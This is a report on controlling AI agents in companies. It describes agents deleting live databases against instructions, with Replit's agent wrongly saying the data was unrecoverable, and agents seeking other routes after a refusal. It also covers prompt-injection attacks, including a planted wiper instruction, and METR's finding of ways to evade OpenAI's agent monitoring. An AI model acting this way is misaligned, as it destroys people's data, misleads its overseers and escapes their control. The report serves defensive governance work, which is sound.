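In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. Until then, the ban on changes was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to alter the live data.

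The second case occurred at Amazon in December 2025. According to the *Financial Times*, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and it deleted and recreated the environment. This caused a 13-hour interruption, in one region of China, to a service that shows AWS customers their spending. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting. Afterwards, Amazon required a colleague's review for access to live systems. By Amazon's account, the missing controls were narrower permissions and a second approval.

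The third was a deliberate attack. In July 2025, an outsider added instructions to the official version of Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, to delete the user's files and cloud resources. An assistant running with a developer's AWS credentials could have had permission to do both. AWS said the attacker had exploited a GitHub token with overly broad permissions, and that a mistake in the added code had stopped it from working. No customer lost anything, but that was due to luck rather than a control.

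Excessive permissions contributed to all three, as they did to the Capital One breach and the Drift thefts. IBM found that AI-related incidents often had familiar causes, such as vulnerable applications, compromised connections between programs and misconfigured cloud services. Some AI risks are new, however, and the two most costly types of incident in IBM's study were attacks on the models themselves.

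Companies that develop AI also use agents in their own work, and they should understand the risks as well as anyone. Yet OpenAI extended the monitoring of its internal agents after an outside review in 2026. Its expertise had evidently not ensured full monitoring from the start, just as security companies' expertise did not prevent them from losing data through Drift.

### Where agents differ from earlier tools

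Executives often order the adoption of AI, whereas employees adopted shadow IT without telling their managers. WICPA's *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026) reports that top management had told 70% of 431 finance leaders to use AI in finance, and that 34% had fully integrated agents into financial planning. Amazon reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Support from the top, which RPA also had, changes which controls are likely to fail. A rule that requires management approval does little to slow a project that management has demanded, and staff who report a problem may seem to be resisting the company's strategy.

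Executives can encourage unapproved use. Some of the Australian participants said their leaders' enthusiasm had made staff feel free to experiment before there were any rules. An employee may therefore be following a general instruction to use AI while breaking a specific rule about which tool to use.

Agents also choose their own steps, so a reviewer cannot read those steps beforehand, as they could with an RPA bot. An agent may reach its goal in a way nobody considered, as Kiro did when it deleted an environment to fix it. Even a system that stays within its permissions can cause trouble. One Australian participant described an AI analysis that revealed a colleague's pay by combining information the user was already allowed to see.

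Small risks accumulate over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, it would complete ten steps without one 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real mistakes are not independent, and an agent may notice and correct some of them. Still, the calculation shows why many organizations have a person step in after about ten steps, and why removing that limit to save time makes a serious mistake more likely.

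The text an agent reads can redirect it, which was not true of a bot or a spreadsheet. An AI model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose a company's agent reads customer emails and can look up orders. An attacker emails it an instruction to forward the last 50 orders to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the company's systems register a valid request from an authorized account. This attack is called prompt injection, and IBM put the average cost of an incident involving it at $5.89 million.

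The attack on Capital One was similar in that the attacker tricked the bank's own firewall into using its permissions. But that attack depended on a misconfiguration that the bank could have found and corrected. An agent that reads email or web pages is open to prompt injection even when it is configured correctly, because of how it works.

Agents act faster than most organizations review them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 59% monitored their agents periodically. Only 32.2% of EMA's respondents could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 720 actions in two hours.

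Knight Capital's trading software was far faster than AI agents, so speed is not new. But the fault at Knight was in code that had been on its servers for nine years, and a thorough review could have found it. When an agent chooses a harmful step during a task, there may be no faulty line of code to find beforehand.

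## Which earlier remedies fit AI agents?

A company can decide in advance what an AI agent can reach and how long its access lasts, even though it can't read the agent's steps before the agent takes them. Earlier remedies that set these limits, such as safer defaults and expiring credentials, therefore fit agents well. Remedies that depend on a person noticing a problem fit poorly, because agents make more requests than people are willing to read.

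### Safer defaults

Safer default settings have the best record of the earlier remedies, since Microsoft and Google both measured fewer compromised accounts where they had turned on extra login steps. Four defaults matter most for agents. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests:

- The agent works in an isolated space, often called a sandbox, on copies of the files it needs. If it deletes one by mistake, the original survives.
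- It has narrow permissions, so it can look up orders and issue refunds but cannot change prices or read staff records.
- Its credentials expire when the task ends. A thief who finds them a month later cannot use them.
- An employee has to approve any refund over $100. The payment system enforces this limit, so the agent doesn't decide when to ask.

Expiring credentials are far from universal, even for AI services only a few years old. As noted earlier, 97% of Azure organizations keep the long-lived keys that Microsoft creates by default with certain AI services. By contrast, Datadog found that nearly half of the organizations using Google's Gemini used its long-lived keys, compared with 17% of those using Amazon's Bedrock. The Azure figure counts organizations where the keys exist, while the other two count organizations that use them, so the effect of the default is probably smaller than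 the figures suggest.

Criminals who steal such a key can run AI models at the company's expense or sell the access. More companies are becoming exposed to this risk. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the share of Azure organizations using cloud AI services rose from 11% to 16%. If few organizations stopped, almost a third of current users started within that year, and a safer default could have protected them from the beginning. For older services, Microsoft could warn customers and then switch off keys that nobody has used for a long time.

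### Do people read what they approve?

Human approval is the most familiar control over AI agents, but the evidence that it works is poor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

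Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

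Other studies point the same way:

- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, whom they recruited online. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look.
- *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people before an experiment. Three said they read requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to make them go away.
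- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Carefully reviewing an agent's code does not replace reviewing its actions, because a command can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Awareness of the risks doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, though this may be because they use agents more.

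Approval requests are often hard to judge. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving it lets the script do whatever its code contains. Refusing a request may not stop the agent from pursuing its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another route after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected only to one command, but not if the user objected to the goal.

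### Replacing the click with an automatic check

In August 2026, Anthropic made a different control, "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. In a test, it blocked 937 (89.0%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands given to the paid testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so applying both checks to every command would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

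This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but weaker evidence of how well the program works in a real company. Anthropic tested its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer responsible for a company's live database might check commands more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for software to recognize. Even after Anthropic had strengthened the program, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, designed to get past it.

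Another of Anthropic's tests provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. An outside firm made 720 attempts to redirect each of three Claude models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. Without any permission checks, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about two of 2,160 attempts. The firm had also developed its attacks against an older model, so attackers who target the newer ones may do better.

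Auto mode can spread much faster than a default for new servers, because a developer may start several sessions a day. But people who had chosen their own setting kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch, and a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic initially left out large companies' plans to give their administrators time to review the change. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

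Human oversight seems to work better when people make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan gives the reader something to disagree with, although users probably rejected some plans because of quality rather than safety.

Isolation also reduces the number of permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer requests when Claude Code works in a sandbox. A session with 100 requests would have 16, so the user would never reach the point at which testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. But even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17%. The sandbox therefore has to prevent most of the damage, which it can do only if it is configured correctly. Anthropic calls this approach safe but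 high-maintenance, since each new capability needs its own settings. A team tired of adjusting the sandbox may turn it off, much as developers loosened permissions after too many "access denied" errors.

A permanent permission can also be narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that let people permanently allow an action within a boundary, such as one project folder. People granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with the ordinary buttons. This suggests that many people who click "Always Allow" would accept a safer version if it were just as easy.

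### A register with owners and end dates

Defaults do little for agents that are already running. A company needs a register of those agents that lists each one's own identity, named owner, end date and shutdown method. GSA's retired bots and Klue's forgotten credential show how long access can last without these controls.

In the earlier waves, inventories alone didn't get old accounts closed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends that companies also regularly compare their register with the agents actually running and deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed. This makes the register a preventive control, because an unregistered agent can't log in to the company's systems.

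End dates can work in the same way. If an agent's access stops on June 30 unless its owner renews it, a forgotten agent loses its access instead of keeping it indefinitely. However, owners may get used to renewing without thinking. A company could ask for renewals less often but require the owner to show each time that somebody still uses the agent's work.

The off switch has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials, because a stolen token can keep working after the agent stops. It also has to do the same for any agents that the first one started. Staff should test it before they need it. Knight Capital had a limit on its trading account but had not connected it to the software placing the orders.

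### Finding agents that nobody registered

Some agents will never appear in a register unless someone looks for them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how to find them. Canale and Soulis built a free program that scans a Windows computer every hour for signs of AI agents. It doesn't read prompts or files, and it doesn't block anything. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice they have to acknowledge.

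An agent is hard to recognize by behavior alone because programs that download and install software also contact outside services and run commands. The detector therefore uses a catalog of 184 addresses to check whether a program that runs commands also contacts a known provider of AI models. It also looks for installed products and configuration files.

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs, and ran the test five times with an ordinary user's rights.

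| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known products only | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior only, narrower rule | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior only, broader rule | 10 | 4 |
| The new detector | 12 | 0 |

The table counts an agent as found if the detector caught it in most of the five runs, and two of the 12 were caught in only three. The researchers had also changed two of the detector's rules after earlier versions failed on the same test, so the result is partly a check that those fixes worked. The detector raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only nine harmless programs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in three.

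The agents the detector misses matter more than its score. It missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual Linux system on the same laptop, and one that reached its AI model through an unknown intermediary. It also cannot detect agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud or on personal devices. Some providers share internet addresses with unrelated services, and the detector could identify connections to them for at most about five minutes after an agent started, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that had kept such a connection open for longer.

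Repeated scans can catch some agents that a single scan misses. In a separate experiment, an agent that was active on and off appeared in 15 of 40 scans. If it worked throughout an eight-hour day and each hourly scan had the same independent chance of detecting it, the chance of at least one detection would be 98% (1 − 0.625⁸). The detector is therefore more useful for finding agents that people use all day than for finding scripts that run briefly each night.

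Canale and Soulis also explain why retiring agents could matter more than retiring earlier software. An agent can create scripts and even further agents, which nobody approved either. Suppose a company retires a share *d* of its unapproved programs each month, existing programs create new ones at a rate *g*, and staff add *a* programs per employee. If *g* is larger than *d*, the number grows exponentially. If it is smaller, the number per employee settles at

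*a* / (*d* − *g*)

The paper's illustrative values are 0.5 for *a* and 0.10 for *g*. With these values, the number of programs grows exponentially if a company retires 5% of them a month. It levels off at 10 per employee if the company retires 15%, and at five if it retires 20%. But nobody has measured *g*, and the true value may be close to zero, so we can't conclude from the model that any company is near the threshold.

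### Would a ban work better?

Forbidding AI agents may do little to reduce risk at a company that cannot find them all. In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) modeled how well companies control AI tools that employees use through personal accounts. They concluded that prohibition leaves the risk close to its starting level.

This result follows from the way they defined prohibition. Their measure of the remaining gap is the share of the protection in standard AI frameworks that a company cannot enforce:

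gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × *C*)

Here *C* is the share of seven kinds of technical control that the company uses, such as web filters and tools that stop sensitive data from leaving. Bello and Hastings define prohibition as a written ban with no technical controls, so *C* is zero and the gap stays at 0.77. With all seven controls, the gap falls to 0.08. A company that backed its ban with only a web filter would have one of the seven controls and a gap of 0.67. The researchers chose these parameters partly from earlier literature and partly by assumption, and they state that the model is not empirical.

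The model therefore supports an argument against unenforced bans, but it doesn't show what an enforced ban would do. Better evidence comes from the Defense Department's messaging rules and Italy's ban on ChatGPT, where some people found ways around the restrictions.

A case that Bello and Hastings describe also shows the limits of enforcement. In 2026, an employee of a community bank used a personal account on a personal device to upload customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. Blocking sites on the bank's network does little to stop uploads from a personal device, but restricting access to customer records works on any device because it keeps employees from obtaining the data in the first place. A ban is easier to enforce when it covers a particular power, such as changing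 payroll records, because the company controls the payroll system.

### Guidance and laws

The earlier rule with the best results was a US directive that set deadlines for federal agencies to fix known software flaws. AI agents have no equivalent rule yet. CISA (2026), which issued the directive, announced the joint guidance on agents on May 1, but it is only advisory.

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and widening their access in stages. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would work, or whether the task is needed at all. In one of their examples, an organization gives an agent broad file access so that it can install security updates. An employee also asks it to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them even though the employee has no authority over them. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no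 write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organizations need a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

Organizations can ignore the guidance because it has no deadlines and nobody checks compliance. Some of its recommendations would suit a binding rule. For example, CISA could require agencies to disable any agent credential unused for 90 days. An outside auditor could confirm this from account records much more easily than they could check for "strong governance."

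The European Union has postponed its binding duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The AI Act's rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force. Companies have at least 16 more months to put agents to high-risk uses before the duties apply. Even then, many office agents, such as one that sorts invoices, would probably fall outside the rules.

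American state AI laws mostly apply to the companies that develop the largest models. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 has required published frameworks since January 2026 and allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

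These laws may reveal problems that affect many customers, and the Illinois audits provide the outside check that was missing at Knight and GSA. But the laws don't require an ordinary retailer to list its agents or limit what those agents can do.

### What insurers are changing

Insurers could require controls over agents, as they once asked for multi-factor authentication, but the clearest change in 2026 has been to exclude AI from some policies. In January, the organization that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

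Insurers can choose whether to use the standard exclusion, and Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may still cover some losses, such as business interruption. The insurer Berkley has written its own, broader exclusion. It is unclear how many customers these changes affect. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers were filing more AI exclusions, but that how widely they were used might not become clear until policies came up for renewal.

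An insurance exclusion makes a company bear more of its own losses, which should give it a stronger reason to control its agents, but only if the managers who deploy them know about the exclusion. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that many companies have lost cover without realizing it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this claim because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

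Even cyber policies that don't mention AI may leave coverage uncertain. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether an autonomous agent fits the usual definition of an attacker, and over who is liable for what it does. If a company's own agent deletes its data using valid credentials, the insurer might argue that no attack took place. A policy would do more to encourage controls if it covered such losses on condition that the company gave agents expiring credentials and tested its backups, provided the insurer checked the company's answers about these measures.

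### What AI developers do with their own models

The companies that build AI models also deploy them internally, and some have begun to delay that use or let outsiders examine it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The company calls this an experiment.

Two weeks without a serious failure would reveal little by themselves, because even a risky model would probably have none in that time. The wait is useful if staff spend it attacking the model, testing their monitoring and fixing what they find. Test results must also be able to extend the wait, since otherwise it is only a short delay.

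Outside evaluators have already produced a more concrete result. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The review coincided with an increase in monitoring, but nobody has measured whether it prevented harm.

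Both companies have since made this kind of access more regular. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organizations that will work inside the company within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

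These arrangements resemble the outside checks that worked best in the past, but they are voluntary, and the developers agree to the terms. They also concern the developers' own systems, so an evaluator inside Anthropic can't see whether a customer has given its refund agent access to the payroll.

### A company with 200 agents

A hypothetical company shows how the main measures fit together. It has 200 agents, all with broad permissions and keys that never expire, but it is aware of only 150. Thirty of the others run on company laptops, and 20 run on personal devices or in outside cloud services. Over the next year, staff add 100 more agents.

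The company takes three measures. It puts safer defaults on the platform where staff build approved agents. It starts a register and, after a deadline, cuts off any listed agent that has no owner or still uses an old key without an approved exception. It also scans its laptops. In the table, an agent counts as controlled if it has narrow permissions and expiring credentials, or if the company has switched it off.

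| Agents | Number | Measure that reaches them | Controlled after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, on the company's platform | 80 | Safer defaults | 76 |
| Existing, known to the company | 150 | Register with a deadline | 130 |
| Existing, unlisted, on company laptops | 30 | Laptop scans | 20 |
| New, unlisted, on company laptops | 12 | Laptop scans | 8 |
| Existing, outside the company's systems | 20 | None | 0 |
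| New, outside the company's systems | 8 | None | 0 |
| All | 300 | | 234 |

The defaults control 76 of the 100 new agents but none of the old ones, so defaults alone would cover only 25% of all agents (76 / 300). Adding the register raises coverage to 69%, and the scans bring it to 78%.

The company's reports would hardly show the benefit of the scans. Without them, the company would know about 230 agents and report coverage of 90% (206 / 230). With them, it would know about 258 and report 91% (234 / 258). Actual coverage would rise by nine percentage points, but reported coverage by only one. A manager who judged the scans by the reported figure might cancel them.

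The company knows about 24 of the 66 agents that remain uncontrolled. Developers loosened the settings on four of the new ones, and 20 old ones have exceptions because they depend on software that can't use expiring keys. These older agents could be among the most dangerous, since old systems often handle payments or customer records. The scans missed another 14 agents on laptops.

The last 28 run where the company can't scan or register them. It can still limit the data they reach by narrowing employees' own permissions and removing old connections to its databases. An employee could still copy text into a personal account by hand, but would have less to copy.

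Controlling an agent's access doesn't guarantee that it will make good decisions. The retailer's refund agent might have expiring credentials, a named owner and a $100 limit on each refund it issues without approval, but a fraudulent email could still lead it to issue 500 refunds of $99 each, at a total cost of $49,500. The payment system would also need a daily cap on total refunds.
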